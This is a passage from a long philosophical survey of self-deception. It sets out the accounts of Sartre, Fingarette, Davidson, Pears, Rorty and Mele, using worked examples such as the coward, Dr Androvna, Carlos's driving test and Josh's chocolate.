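Sartre admits that a liar could use the same ambiguous ideas to fool somebody else. In self-deception the person at least partly believes them, which is why Sartre calls it bad *faith*. He uses "belief" to mean accepting something that one can't directly see is true. For example, he believes that his friend Pierre likes him. He can't observe the friendship itself, but he decides to trust the signs of it and acts as if he were certain.

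Beliefs like this always go beyond the evidence, and the believer is dimly aware that they do. Someone who wants to believe something can exploit this. Sartre's example is a coward who would like to think he is brave, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody is brave or cowardly in the way that a table is square, so no list of past episodes finally settles the question.
2. Any belief in his own courage must therefore go beyond the evidence, as every belief of this kind does.
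3. So he shouldn't expect to be fully persuaded, and one occasion on which he stood his ground will do.
4. The opposing belief, that he is a coward, is also only a belief, so he needn't give in to it.

The man relies on what Sartre calls "non-persuasive evidence". He notices that it isn't persuasive but is satisfied anyway, because he resolved from the start "not to demand too much". He weighs the evidence by a lax standard and accepts the result, so he doesn't need to perform a separate act of lying. This makes the dynamic paradox much weaker, because he only has to be aware of weighing evidence and finding it sufficient. The static paradox is also much weaker, because he half believes that he is brave and half believes that he isn't.

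Sartre goes too far when he claims that to know one believes something is no longer to believe it. A woman who says "I believe the train leaves at nine" may know she could be mistaken and still believe it enough to set her alarm for seven. His account of bad faith needs only the weaker claim that beliefs about courage, love and friendship usually go beyond the evidence, which leaves people some room to decide how strict a standard of evidence to apply.

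The account works less well for Androvna. A tumour is not ambiguous, and no freedom to go beyond it could make "I have cancer" less than true. She could tell herself that no scan is ever conclusive, but she doesn't think this about her patients' scans. She would then be applying a strict standard to her patients and a lax one to herself, and would have to avoid comparing the two. Theories that treat self-deception as unintended bias explain her case more easily.

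Someone who is only half persuaded is in a fragile state. Sartre calls it "metastable", which his translator, Hazel Barnes, explains as "subject to sudden changes or transitions". Bad faith can still last for years, and Sartre thinks it is the normal condition of a great many people, though they are liable to abrupt awakenings. He adds that it tends to keep itself going, as sleep does. This fits Androvna rather well, since she might write her letters at two in the morning and be sure again by breakfast that she is well.

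### Whether this is the unconscious renamed

Sartre's example of counting cigarettes suggests a reply to Sackeim's charge that pre-reflective awareness is much the same as an unconscious idea. You can say that you are counting as soon as anyone asks, but Freud's patient can't report a repressed wish. Pre-reflective awareness is more like what Freud called latent knowledge, such as your knowledge of your mother's first name, except that the awareness is supposed to be present throughout the activity.

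This reply fails in the cases that matter most. The woman in the café will notice her hand if you ask where it is, but if you ask whether she is avoiding a decision, she may deny it and mean what she says. Asking her then has not made her notice the avoidance, so it looks unconscious after all. Sartre could say that her denial is more bad faith, which is how he treats Stekel's patients when they deny their pleasure. But then nothing she said could count against his claim that she is aware of what she is doing. Critics often make the same complaint about Freud, whose theory can treat a patient's denial as resistance.

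Freud and Sartre still differ over who does the avoiding. Freud thinks a process in the woman diverts her attention, while Sartre thinks she diverts it herself and could stop. If people promptly dropped their self-deceptions once these became seriously harmful, that would favour Sartre. The businesswoman who takes out a loan because she expects profits that will never come is a reason to doubt that they do.

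### Whether anyone chooses the low standard

If the coward openly decided to accept weak evidence because he wanted to feel brave, he would have good reason to distrust the resulting belief. So it seems he must also hide this decision from himself, and then hide whatever he does to hide it. Sartre would then face much the same regress that he found in Freud.

Sartre answers that the project of bad faith is itself in bad faith. A person gets into it much as she falls asleep, without a deliberate decision. She can lie down and close her eyes, but she can't watch herself drop off. She can also use bad faith's lax standard of evidence to defend that standard. If the coward asks whether one brave afternoon is enough to show that he is brave, he judges by the same standard and concludes that it is. He needs no further trick to protect the standard, so the regress stops.

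This explains how a lax standard lasts, but not how someone with ordinary standards comes to adopt one. Sartre more or less refuses the question, saying that to the extent that he could be persuaded in this way, he always had been.

Ronald Santoni, another Sartre scholar, concludes that bad faith is cynical, since people freely adopt and maintain its attitude to evidence. Webber replies that bad faith is manipulative and self-serving but not cynical, because cynicism requires explicit knowledge of what one is doing. On his reading, bad faith is the project of regarding one's own character as fixed. He thinks people can pursue this project without ever having considered it, just as most people pursue the project of staying alive.

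Webber also explains how a project can distort evidence without the person noticing. People's projects affect what they experience as a reason. A sign telling you to keep off the grass looks like a reason to go round if you value such rules, but a reason to walk across if you enjoy defying them. Someone whose project is to have a fixed character will find one when he examines himself. He doesn't have to distort the evidence knowingly, because his project has already shaped how it appears to him.

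Webber is probably right about what Sartre meant, since Sartre explicitly denies that bad faith contains a cynical lie. Webber does allow that someone who briefly saw what he had been doing and deliberately went back to it would be cynical. But this defence makes bad faith less like deception. A man who has never known that he was bending the evidence is more like someone with a biased upbringing than like a liar. Webber also concedes that if everyone is free to give up bad faith, it is hard to explain why it is so common. Social pressure can make people act as if they had fixed natures, but it can't make them believe it, so Sartre has to treat the prevalence of bad faith as an enormous coincidence.

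### Whether good faith is the cure

If bad faith relies on a low standard of evidence, one would expect a proper standard to cure it, and Sartre does contrast bad faith with the "critical thought of good faith". Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff report that Joseph Catalano and Santoni accordingly treat good faith as facing up to one's freedom, and that Katherine Morris treats it as examining the evidence critically.

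Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff think these readings are mistaken. Sartre describes good faith as another kind of flight, and says in a footnote that it makes no difference whether one is in good or bad faith. On their reading, someone in good faith takes the evidence at face value and treats a person as simply being whatever it shows. Jones is in good faith in this sense when he infers from his WhatsApp message that he is a coward by nature.

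Webber agrees that good faith is a form of bad faith but thinks it is the better form, because the belief at least follows the evidence, even if the person is too certain of it. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff reply that this is like preferring horoscopes to crystal balls because horoscopes take account of astrological facts.

The comparison is unfair because, unlike the position of Saturn, the fact that a man ran away the last four times is good evidence of whether he will run away tomorrow. If he says "I am a coward and always will be", he is wrong about "always", but his self-report is still more useful to someone choosing a climbing partner than that of a coward who thinks he is brave. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff have a stronger argument if the question is whether he takes responsibility for himself, because he can describe himself accurately and still be making an excuse.

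Sartre calls the real escape from bad faith authenticity, but he declines to describe it in *Being and Nothingness*. Webber suggests that people become authentic by proportioning their beliefs to the evidence, which would lead them to see that they can change their projects. For Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff, authenticity means accepting that facts and freedom will always be in tension. An authentic friend of Pierre's would know that their friendship depends both on what Pierre does and on his own willingness to keep treating Pierre as a friend.

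### Fingarette on not spelling things out

In *Self-Deception* (1969), the American philosopher Herbert Fingarette offered a simpler theory that does not divide the mind. According to a summary by City Ethics, a site about ethics in government, people spell out to themselves what they are doing only when they have a special reason to. They often avoid spelling it out when they have a reason not to, as in cases of misconduct.

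Suppose a councillor keeps steering contracts to his brother-in-law, and thinks of each one as going to a firm he can trust. He knows who owns the firm and would say so at a family dinner. But he has never said to himself "I am giving public money to my relatives", and he has good reason not to. He can deceive himself in this way without holding both a false belief that he is impartial and a true belief that he isn't. He must also avoid spelling out to himself that he is avoiding something, but this is easier than it sounds, since people don't comment to themselves on most of what they do.

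Fingarette has less to explain than Sartre, who assumes that a person is aware of everything he does and so must explain how he can miss something. Fingarette assumes that a person tells himself very little, so he only has to explain why the person doesn't tell himself about this subject even when there is good reason to.

But the councillor is silent only about some things, so Sartre's question about the censor applies to him too. How does he know what to avoid? Fingarette can answer that avoiding it is a skill, like that of a driver deep in conversation who steers round potholes without remarking on them, even to herself. She still has to see the potholes, and something must likewise alert the councillor to what he avoids. The discomfort that could steer Freud's patient away from a subject would probably do this.

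Fingarette's theory still divides the mind to some extent. *Self-Deception and the Splitting of the Ego* (2019), a set of notes on this approach to psychoanalysis, describes a "counter-ego" that therapy integrates into the ego. The patient has disavowed something, or refused to accept it as his own, and the therapist helps him avow it. In avowing it, the patient not only makes a sincere statement but also gives up his defence. This division is milder than Freud's because the patient creates it by disowning part of his life and can end it by avowing that part.

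### Freud and Sartre compared

| | Freud | Sartre |
|---|---|---|
| Who deceives | The censor or, in the later theory, an unconscious part of the ego | The person, who is aware of what she is doing but doesn't attend to it |
| Who is deceived | The conscious part of the person | The same person, though never completely |
| What is known | The person has no conscious knowledge of the repressed wish, and no second consciousness inside her knows it either | The person is pre-reflectively aware of the unwelcome truth and of evading it |
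| What her own testimony is worth | An honest denial counts for little, because she can't report what she has repressed. Gaps, symptoms and resistance are better evidence | It is good evidence of simple activities and can be sincere about past episodes. It is poor evidence of what kind of person she is, even when she confesses |

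## Later theories of the divided mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took a position between Freud's and Sartre's. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (Davidson, 1982), he defended Freud's general idea that a mind has parts, but the parts he proposed do far less than Freud's. Some later philosophers gave the parts more independence, and others argued that irrationality can be explained without them.

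### Causes that are not reasons

Suppose a man goes running because he wants to be healthy and thinks running will help. His desire and belief cause him to run, and they also show why running made sense to him. Davidson thinks every explanation of an intentional action has both features. Explanations of beliefs usually have them too. If a farmer expects rain to help his crops because it helped them last year, his evidence both causes his belief and supports it.

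When someone is irrational, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Davidson imagines a young man who wishes so much for shapely calves that he comes to believe he has them. The wish gives him a reason to want this pleasant belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

Davidson's argument for dividing the mind starts from such causes:

1. In cases of irrationality, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.
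2. If we describe the cause as a blind force, like a blow to the head, we lose the irrationality. A blow might leave a man with a false belief, but it wouldn't show that he had reasoned badly.
3. If we describe the cause as a thought or desire, we expect it to explain its effect by giving a reason for it, and here it doesn't.
4. But one person's thoughts often cause another person's thoughts without being reasons for them, and nobody finds this puzzling.
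5. So an irrational person's mind must contain parts that are related in something like the way two people are.

To illustrate the fourth step, he supposes that you want your neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there. She longs for a closer look and comes in. Your wish caused her longing, but it was not her reason for coming, and she may know nothing about it.

Davidson claims much less about the parts of the mind than Freud did. He doesn't say how many there are, how long they last or how they arise. A part is a group of beliefs and desires that is more consistent than the person's mind as a whole, and its boundary lies where one state causes another without being a reason for it. Parts can share beliefs and desires, so he compares them to overlapping territories. The beliefs and desires in a part can combine to produce effects, much as they do when a person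 acts, but they don't need a little agent inside the part to direct them, so Davidson avoids the regress of inner agents.

The parts don't have to be unconscious either. Davidson borrows a story from Freud about a man who throws a fallen branch into a hedge, worries on the tram home that it might stick out and hurt someone, and goes back to move it. If the man goes back even though he thinks it isn't worth the trouble, all things considered, he shows weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgement. He may know what he is doing, and why, and that it is silly. Davidson thinks unconscious thoughts help to explain cases in which people deny their own motives, but he doesn't need them to explain how irrationality is possible.

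He also admits that a mental cause that isn't a reason doesn't always make someone irrational. Humming a tune may help you remember a name, for example, though the tune is not a reason for the name. Similarly, a man who disapproves of his own envy may train himself out of it. His disapproval is separate from the envy and changes it, so one part of a mind can act on another in the same way in self-improvement as in self-deception.

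### Carlos and his driving test

Davidson's *Deception and Division* (1986) applies these ideas to self-deception. In its example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He realises that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail again. The thought is painful, so he would be better off believing he will pass. He plays down his past failures, dwells on whatever is encouraging, and comes to believe he will pass, though he still thinks the evidence against it is stronger.

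Carlos has broken the principle of total evidence. Davidson calls this "weakness of the warrant", by analogy with weakness of will. Self-deception also requires that the person have a motive for the lapse and help to bring it about.

Missing the obvious isn't enough for self-deception. Davidson recalls hiring a guide to find cheetahs in a Kenyan national park. Afterwards he remarked to his companion that the man had a high voice, was called Helen and wore a skirt. Davidson had excellent evidence that the guide was a woman, but the possibility hadn't occurred to him, so he had been stupid rather than self-deceived.

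According to Davidson, Carlos becomes irrational when his wish to avoid pain makes him set aside the principle of total evidence. It isn't irrational to want to avoid pain, to want a comforting belief, or even to take steps to acquire one. But Carlos's wish gives him a motive for ignoring the principle without giving him a reason to think it is wrong. So the boundary in his mind separates the principle from the thinking that leads him to expect a pass.

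In the most extreme cases, the boundary also shuts out the unwelcome belief that motivates the self-deception. Carlos then believes both that he will fail and that he will pass, which satisfies the dual-belief requirement, but he never puts the two beliefs together. The unwelcome belief still affects him, because it gives him a reason to keep working at the welcome one. Both beliefs depend on the same knowledge of cars, tests and examiners, or they wouldn't contradict each other, so Davidson doesn't picture two separate stores of information. He says that nobody finds these boundaries by introspection, and calls them "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities".

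Davidson's treatment of the dynamic paradox depends on distinguishing deceiving oneself from lying to oneself. A liar must intend to misrepresent what she believes, and must also intend that her victim not notice this intention. Nobody could do that to herself, because she would have to act on an intention while intending not to notice it. But a balding man can make himself feel less bald by choosing flattering mirrors and lighting, without having to tell himself anything false.

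This makes the dynamic paradox easier to escape but doesn't remove it. Davidson still says the man intends to change his own belief, and if the man knows he picked the lamp for this purpose, he ought to distrust what he sees in the mirror. Davidson's best reply is that the man would need the principle of total evidence to draw that conclusion, and he has set that principle aside. He would then be in much the same position as Sartre's coward, whose low standard of evidence also keeps him from criticizing that standard.

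The British philosopher David Pears thought that a self-deceiver must forget, or otherwise hide from himself, how he came to hold his belief. Davidson replies that such a person would end up in a pleasantly consistent state of mind, with nothing irrational left to explain. Davidson thinks Carlos is more likely to stay uneasy, because he still has to take the test, can still remember the last two, and must keep in mind what he is avoiding.

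### Stronger divisions

Pears also gave the parts of the mind a larger role. According to Henden's *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), Pears treats them as rational centres of agency that can plan and manipulate. His theory starts from what he calls a cautionary belief, the belief that a certain thought or action would be irrational. Such a belief is normally enough to stop a person from thinking or acting that way. When it doesn't, Pears concludes that part of her mind has kept it from having its usual effect.

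Androvna presumably knows that doctors are poor judges of their own symptoms. On Pears's view, a part of her that wants to spare her the truth might keep this knowledge from influencing her. It could distract her, distort the evidence or invent new reasons to think she is well. This would explain why self-deceivers can be so resourceful. Pears also posits a divided mind only in people who have some idea that they are being irrational, whereas Davidson's argument seems to imply one in anyone who believes something because they wish it were true.

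But a part that could do all this would be a lot like a person. Van Leeuwen points out it would need the goal of deceiving, a belief in the unwelcome truth, a way to pass information to the rest of the mind, and knowledge of what the rest of the mind already knows. In 1988 the philosopher Mark Johnston objected that such a theory makes the self-deceiver "a victim of something like multiple-personality". He was criticising Davidson, but the objection applies better to Pears. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pears sometimes seems willing to treat a part of the mind as an agent, while Davidson firmly refuses to.

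Henden himself objects that Pears's account is circular. Pears identifies the irrational part by the failure of the cautionary belief to have its normal effect, but he also says that the irrational part caused this failure. By his account, the irrational part doesn't exist until the failure happens, so it couldn't have caused the failure.

Sebastian Gardner avoids the circle by supposing that the parts are there all along. On his view, each part is a lasting group of attitudes organised around one of the person's goals, such as pleasure or achievement. If a woman at a party wants another drink, her desire joins the group organised around pleasure and gains strength from it. Henden accepts that minds may well contain such groups, but objects that if everything people do comes from one group or another, that includes what she does when she sensibly goes home. So the groups don't explain why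 her desire for a drink was stronger this time than her desire to follow her own judgement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty's 1988 theory divides the self more strongly than Pears's, because the deceiving part is fairly autonomous and has its own beliefs, desires and intentions. By 1994 she was less committed to this picture. In *User-Friendly Self-Deception*, she describes the self as a set of relatively independent, often poorly integrated subsystems, with no central scanner watching over them. She sees no need to decide whether each subsystem is like a little person or much simpler.

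Habit and attention alone can explain many of her examples. A nervous new teacher ignores her students' boredom because she can't bear to notice it. Years later she is confident, even self-important, but she still ignores it out of habit. A gambler who doesn't want to notice her lover eyeing other people arranges to meet him at the casino rather than the disco, because she will be watching the tables there.

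Rorty can also answer Krstić's objection that if one part of a person deceives another, the person hasn't deceived *herself*. Rorty says a subsystem's strategies count as self-deceptive when the subsystem is central to some aspect of the person's identity. The remaining question of whether self-deception is coherent then becomes "a verbal puzzle".

This answer works well enough for the teacher, but less well for Androvna. Being a cancer specialist is among the most central parts of her identity, and that part of her recognises the signs. If a more marginal fear hides them from her, it isn't clear by Rorty's test that she is deceiving herself. Rorty also says the subsystems are in close communication, and remarks that Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde both knew their way home. This is surely realistic, but it makes it harder to see how one subsystem could keep information from another.

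### Whether the mind has to be divided at all

John Heil argued in 1989 that Davidson's theory is needlessly complicated. In his example, which Amen quotes at length in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, someone wants to insult a man called Wayne but judges that he had better not. He insults Wayne anyway because his desire to do so is stronger than he thinks it should be. Heil thinks this is enough to explain what happened.

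Amen replies that Heil has described weakness of will without explaining how it is possible. On Davidson's view, the judgement "all things considered, I had better not insult Wayne" doesn't strictly contradict an intention to insult him. A contradiction appears only when we add the principle that one ought to do what one judges best, all things considered. Any rational person accepts this principle. Amen argues that if the judgement, the principle and the intention all belonged to an undivided mind, we would have to say that the person believes an outright contradiction. Davidson thinks we could never have good grounds for saying this about anyone, so Amen concludes that the principle and the intention must belong to different parts of the mind.

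Amen's conclusion is too quick, because people can fail to put their beliefs together for ordinary reasons, such as anger. His version of the theory also fits Davidson's text badly. He puts the desire to insult Wayne and the intention to insult him in parts of the mind that don't overlap, so that the desire can act as a blind cause. Davidson wants the parts to overlap, and he groups a weak-willed action with the desires that support it. This seems right, since the desire is an intelligible reason for the insult, even if better reasons outweigh it, though it isn't a reason for ignoring the principle.

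Henden raises two more serious problems for Davidson's argument. The first is that we can explain the flower example without mentioning two minds. Your wish to see your neighbour in the garden isn't her reason for coming in, because the wish works indirectly, through the flower. In the same way, a woman's desire for wine could make her ignore her principle of doing what she judges best, and ignoring it could lead her to drink. The desire would then cause something it doesn't justify, and we wouldn't need to place it in a separate part of her mind.

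Henden also thinks Davidson overlooks a possibility when he asks us to choose between a blind force and a good reason. The cause could be a bad reason, one the woman herself considers outweighed. The pleasure of a glass of wine counts in favour of drinking it, but not enough. Psychologists can then try to explain why it moves her more than she thinks it should. Perhaps the wine is right in front of her, or she gives too much weight to near rewards, or she gives in to end the discomfort of resisting.

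These criticisms apply only partly to self-deception. Carlos's dread of failing could easily work indirectly, by making him dwell on his charm until he feels confident. But the dread is no evidence that he will pass, so it isn't even a bad reason to think he will. In Davidson's most extreme case, Carlos also has contradictory beliefs, which weakness of will doesn't require. Something has to keep those beliefs apart, so a boundary has a use in self-deception that it may not have in weakness of will.

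It is less clear that Davidson's boundary explains anything. He puts one between any two obviously conflicting beliefs, so saying that Carlos has a boundary in his mind means little more than that he hasn't put the beliefs together. By this standard, even the teacher who forgot that his Thursday class had moved has a divided mind. Henden reports that Davidson's rivals make a similar complaint about weakness of will. Henden thinks the complaint somewhat misses the point, because Davidson uses the division to describe the irrational state, not to explain what produced it. But an explanation of self-deception should identify what keeps the beliefs apart.

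William Talbott (1995), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, sensibly accepts only "innocent" divisions of the mind, those we already need to explain behaviour unrelated to self-deception. Memory provides some of these. For example, a man may be able to type his PIN at a cash machine but not recite it over the phone. If Carlos's failures are stored in his memory but don't come to mind while he thinks about the friendly examiner, his mind is divided in an equally innocent way.

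Pears's scheming subsystem probably fails this test. However, some controversial psychological research since 2008 suggests that people can pursue goals unconsciously and adjust their behaviour as circumstances change. If this is right, an unconscious strategy for avoiding the truth might be a misuse of an ordinary ability. Philosophers dispute whether the research applies to self-deception. Even if it does, it wouldn't show that people contain second agents, because an unconscious goal is not itself an agent.

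### Deceiving a later self

A partition can also separate periods of a person's life. Roy Sorensen (1985) and José Luis Bermúdez (2000) defended theories of this kind. Suppose an official has been doing something illegal. She destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget within a few months that she did so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten. She reads her diary and sincerely believes she is innocent.

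Like the man who writes down the wrong time for a meeting, the official escapes both paradoxes because she never holds both beliefs at once and has forgotten the plan by the time it works. Forgetting isn't always necessary. An atheist might decide to become a believer because it seems the safer bet, and start going to church. If he comes to believe, he may remember why he started and think that God used even a bad motive to bring him to the truth. Johnston says such plans work by "autonomous means", such as fading memory or the tendency to believe what one practises. Once the plan is under way, the person doesn't have to keep it in mind.

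Davidson considers the moral side of such cases in *Who is Fooled?*, where he discusses a journalist's claim that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about trading arms for hostages. If Reagan really had persuaded himself that there was no such deal, and had completely forgotten what he once knew, he wouldn't have been lying when he later denied it to investigators. But if he had done this to avoid the political consequences or the penalty for perjury, he would have been using his future self as an honest messenger to mislead them. Davidson finds it hard to see how this would excuse him. Investigators would have been wrong to take the sincerity of his denial as a sign of good faith.

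Critics accept that people could deceive themselves in this way but doubt that they usually do. Jordan (2022) objects that self-deception often seems to happen immediately. A philosopher might read a rejection letter full of accurate criticisms of her article and still believe that the article is excellent, without having months to forget the criticisms. Levy (2004) adds that many of the drawn-out cases lack the tension typical of self-deception. Unlike Androvna, the official who trusts her diary has no inner conflict.

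The official's belief is also too reasonable. A year later she has a diary, a set of emails and no memory of forging them, and anyone with that evidence would reach the same conclusion. Davidson makes this point about a man who deliberately misdates a meeting in his appointment book. He says this isn't a pure case of self-deception, since the man's original intention no longer sustains his false belief, and that there may be nothing irrational about it. Both have deceived themselves, but only in roughly the way they might have deceived somebody else.

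## Self-deception as motivated bias without intention

Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose, as the official with the forged diary does, but he thinks ordinary self-deception is unintentional. On his account, people in ordinary cases want something to be true, and that desire biases how they handle the evidence. Philosophers call such an account deflationary because it doesn't posit hidden plans or hidden beliefs.

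### Dropping the comparison with deceiving others

Krstić's examples of the wrong capital and the sad face suggested that nobody deceives by mistake or by accident. Mele replies that "deceive" also has a weaker sense, which the Oxford English Dictionary defines as causing someone to believe what is false. He once told his son that the boy's keys were on the desk, wrongly believing it himself. In the weaker sense, he unintentionally deceived his son. People use the same sense when they say "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in the car".

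We call people self-deceived to explain what they say and do, so Mele takes the right account of self-deception to be the one that explains their behaviour best. He doesn't rely on a dictionary, which can't settle which sense of "deceive" applies. He compares this to the question of whether addiction is a disease. If the disease model turned out to explain addicts' behaviour badly, we would give up the model, but we wouldn't conclude that there are no addicts. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on an intention because of the word "deception", but it leaves open whether an intention would explain the behaviour better, and most of the later dispute is about that.

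### The conditions

In 1997 Mele proposed four conditions for deceiving oneself into a new belief. He added two more in an article for *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (Pedrini, 2012), a special issue of a journal. A person enters self-deception in acquiring the belief that *p* if:

1. Her belief that *p* is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats evidence that bears on *p*, or seems to.
3. This biased treatment causes her to believe *p*, and causes it in a normal way.
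4. The evidence she has at the time supports not-*p* better than it supports *p*.
5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance that *p* is false. (Added in 2012.)
6. She reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly thinks that this reasoning is properly directed. (Added in 2012.)

Mele offers these six conditions as jointly sufficient for self-deception, but someone might be self-deceived without meeting all of them. He doesn't think the fourth is necessary, for example, because a person who gathers evidence in a biased way may end up with evidence that favours her false belief.

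The phrase "in a normal way" excludes cases in which a desire leads to a belief only through a freak accident. *Self-deception and the selectivity problem* (Jurjako, 2013) gives the example of a mother who wants to believe that her son is innocent of a crime. She goes to the scene to look for evidence in his favour, slips on a wet floor, hits her head, and wakes up believing he is innocent.

Mele added the fifth condition for critics who think self-deception always involves inner conflict. He added the sixth in response to a case from the philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, in which a hungry cat hears a noise, takes it for the sound of food going into her bowl, and runs to the kitchen. Her hunger has biased her, but few people would say she has deceived herself. A human self-deceiver thinks the question over and believes she is following the evidence.

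Dr Androvna can meet all six conditions if we fill in some details that Rorty's story leaves open. She has cancer, so her belief that she is well is false. Suppose she has lost weight and blames overwork, although she would send a patient with the same symptoms for a scan. She explains her weight loss this way because she is afraid of the disease, and this explanation is why she believes she is well. Her symptoms suggest that she is ill, and she knows there is a real chance that she is. She also thinks she has considered the matter as a doctor should.

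The fifth condition explains the will and the letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele thinks Androvna could write them because she believes there is a significant chance that she has cancer, which is compatible with believing that she doesn't. He says that readers who prefer degrees of belief may take "believes *p*" to mean having more than 0.5 confidence in *p*. If Androvna is 65 per cent confident that she is well, she also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that she has a disease that could kill her, and many people would write letters whether death was much more likely than survival or much less likely. Her suspicion explains a flat denial less well, because someone who is only 65 per cent confident would more naturally say that she is probably fine.

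### How a desire biases belief

Mele's examples show several ways in which wanting something to be true can help someone believe it. One is by leading them to misread the evidence. Sid, a student, is in love with his classmate Roz, who turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get, so he takes her refusals as signs that she loves him. The philosopher who dismisses a referee's accurate criticisms makes a milder version of this mistake, since she only denies that they count against her article.

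Self-deception can arise through selective attention. Beth is twelve, and her father has recently died. She likes to look at photographs that show her as the centre of his attention, and avoids memories of him going off to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite child.

People can also bias the evidence they collect. Betty works for a politician and has heard rumours that he is sexist. She hopes they are false, so she searches his voting record for signs that he isn't and asks her colleagues on the campaign what he is like. She finds some obscure evidence in his favour and misses obvious evidence against him.

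Beth prefers the happy photographs because they are pleasant to look at, but pleasure doesn't readily explain Betty's search through a voting record. Mele's explanation is that desires can trigger biases that also operate without them. Vivid information makes more of an impression than dull information. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may wrongly think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter. When they test a hypothesis, they tend to look for confirming cases and to notice them more readily. Because Betty hopes her candidate isn't sexist, she tests the hypothesis that he isn't, and his decent votes stand out. She can mislead herself this way without intending to, just as people misjudge how many words begin with "r" without intending to.

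Mele answers the dynamic paradox in the same way. Self-deceivers do some things intentionally. Beth, for example, may deliberately linger over a photograph, but she does it for comfort, not to give herself a false belief about her father. She can therefore know what she is doing without having a plan to deceive herself that would make her distrust the resulting belief.

Davidson thought that Carlos, the learner driver, must realise that the evidence is against him, or he would have no motive to tamper with it. Mele replies that someone can feel threatened by evidence before deciding how strong it is. A woman who sees a late message on her husband's phone may be upset whether or not she thinks it outweighs ten years of devotion, and that may be enough to make her look for an innocent explanation.

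### Anxiety as the motive

Mark Johnston and Annette Barnes give anxiety the role that Mele usually gives to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of the evidence suggests otherwise. On an anxiety account, Allison thinks this way because the belief calms her. Johnston calls such a process a mental tropism, after the biological term for a plant's turning towards the light, which serves a purpose without the plant having to intend anything. The discomfort that might steer Freud's patient away from the subject of her sister would work in the same way.

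Johnston and Barnes disagree about whether Allison must also believe the truth. Johnston keeps the dual-belief requirement, so he thinks Allison deceives herself partly by keeping herself from consciously recognising something she already believes. He doesn't require her to intend this, but he still has to explain what keeps her two beliefs apart. Barnes thinks Allison need only be uncertain. This seems the better view of anxiety, since people are often most anxious while waiting for a result.

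### The cost of being wrong

Desire and anxiety don't always bias the beliefs they relate to. To explain when they do, Mele uses two accounts of how people test everyday hypotheses, one by the psychologist Friedrich (1993) and the other by Trope and Liberman (1996). Both start from the idea that people try to avoid the mistakes with the worst consequences for them. A person needs one level of confidence to accept a hypothesis and stop testing it, and another to reject it. The more she would hate to accept it wrongly, the more confidence she needs to accept it. The effort of finding out more also matters.

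A formula can illustrate the idea, though it is simpler than the theory and isn't the psychologists' own. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly believing *p*, let *b* be the cost of wrongly rejecting it, and let *q* be the probability that *p* is true. Believing *p* then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *q* × *b*. Believing is cheaper when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

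If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man, Josh, whose favourite chocolate may come from exploited farmers. Let *p* be "the chocolate is untainted", and suppose its probability is 0.3. If Josh wrongly believes *p*, he loses very little, so *a* is 1. If he wrongly rejects it, he gives up his greatest pleasure for nothing, so *b* is 9. The threshold is therefore 1/10, which is below 0.3, so he accepts *p* although it is probably false.

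Now suppose that Josh works for an organisation that campaigns for fair trade. If he is wrong about the chocolate in his own desk, he loses his credibility, so *a* rises to 9. Giving up the chocolate is now less of a loss, because his colleagues will admire him for it, so *b* falls to 3. The threshold is now 9/12, or 0.75, and he rejects *p*, even though the probability of *p* and his desire for the chocolate to be untainted haven't changed.

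This formula may not be about belief, since it applies equally well to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A woman who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain may take one because she would hate to get wet, even though she doesn't believe that it will rain. Similarly, if Josh thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his chocolate is untainted and eats it anyway, he is only acting as if it were untainted. He may be behaving badly, but he isn't deceived. Mele would have to agree if believing something requires more than 0.5 confidence.

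So the costs lead to self-deception only if they change how confident Josh is. Mele thinks they can, because they influence how people look for evidence and when they stop looking. Josh the customer visits the manufacturer's website, finds a cheerful page about its farmers, and stops there, 70 per cent confident that all is well. Josh the campaigner reads the same page and then phones the supplier. On this version, 0.3 is the probability that an impartial person would arrive at from all the easily available evidence, and Josh the customer never arrives at it. He doesn't have to calculate any costs. Friedrich thinks that an aversion to a particular mistake can automatically trigger a way of testing hypotheses.

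One could find out whether Josh is gambling or deceiving himself by asking him about the chocolate when nothing depends on his answer. If he is gambling, he will say that it is probably tainted, but if he is deceiving himself, he will say that it is fine.

### Why some desires bias belief and others don't

In *Self-deception and Selectivity* (Bermúdez, 2017), José Luis Bermúdez restates an objection to deflationary accounts that he first made twenty years earlier. People badly want many things to be true without being at all biased towards believing them. A woman may be desperate for a job and still expect to be turned down. If desire produces bias in one case and not in another, something else must explain the difference, and Bermúdez thinks it is an intention to acquire the belief.

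Mele's answer appeals to how bad each possible mistake would be for the person forming the belief. In an example Jurjako reports, a CIA agent called Gordon is accused of treason. His parents and colleagues have the same evidence and all want him to be innocent, but his parents conclude that he is innocent and his colleagues that he is guilty. For the parents, the worst mistake would be to condemn an innocent son, whereas the colleagues could lose their lives by trusting a traitor.

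Bermúdez replies that this only reduces the number of unexplained cases. A person has weak enough evidence on many hypotheses to deceive himself about them, and would suffer little from wrongly accepting them, yet he deceives himself about only a few.

Jurjako argues that intentions don't solve the problem either. People often fail to do what they intend, so an intention to believe something doesn't explain why the attempt succeeded. The intention itself also needs explaining, since many of the person's other desires never led to one. If she formed it by chance, we have no explanation. If she consciously decided to form it, self-deception becomes too deliberate to be the everyday kind.

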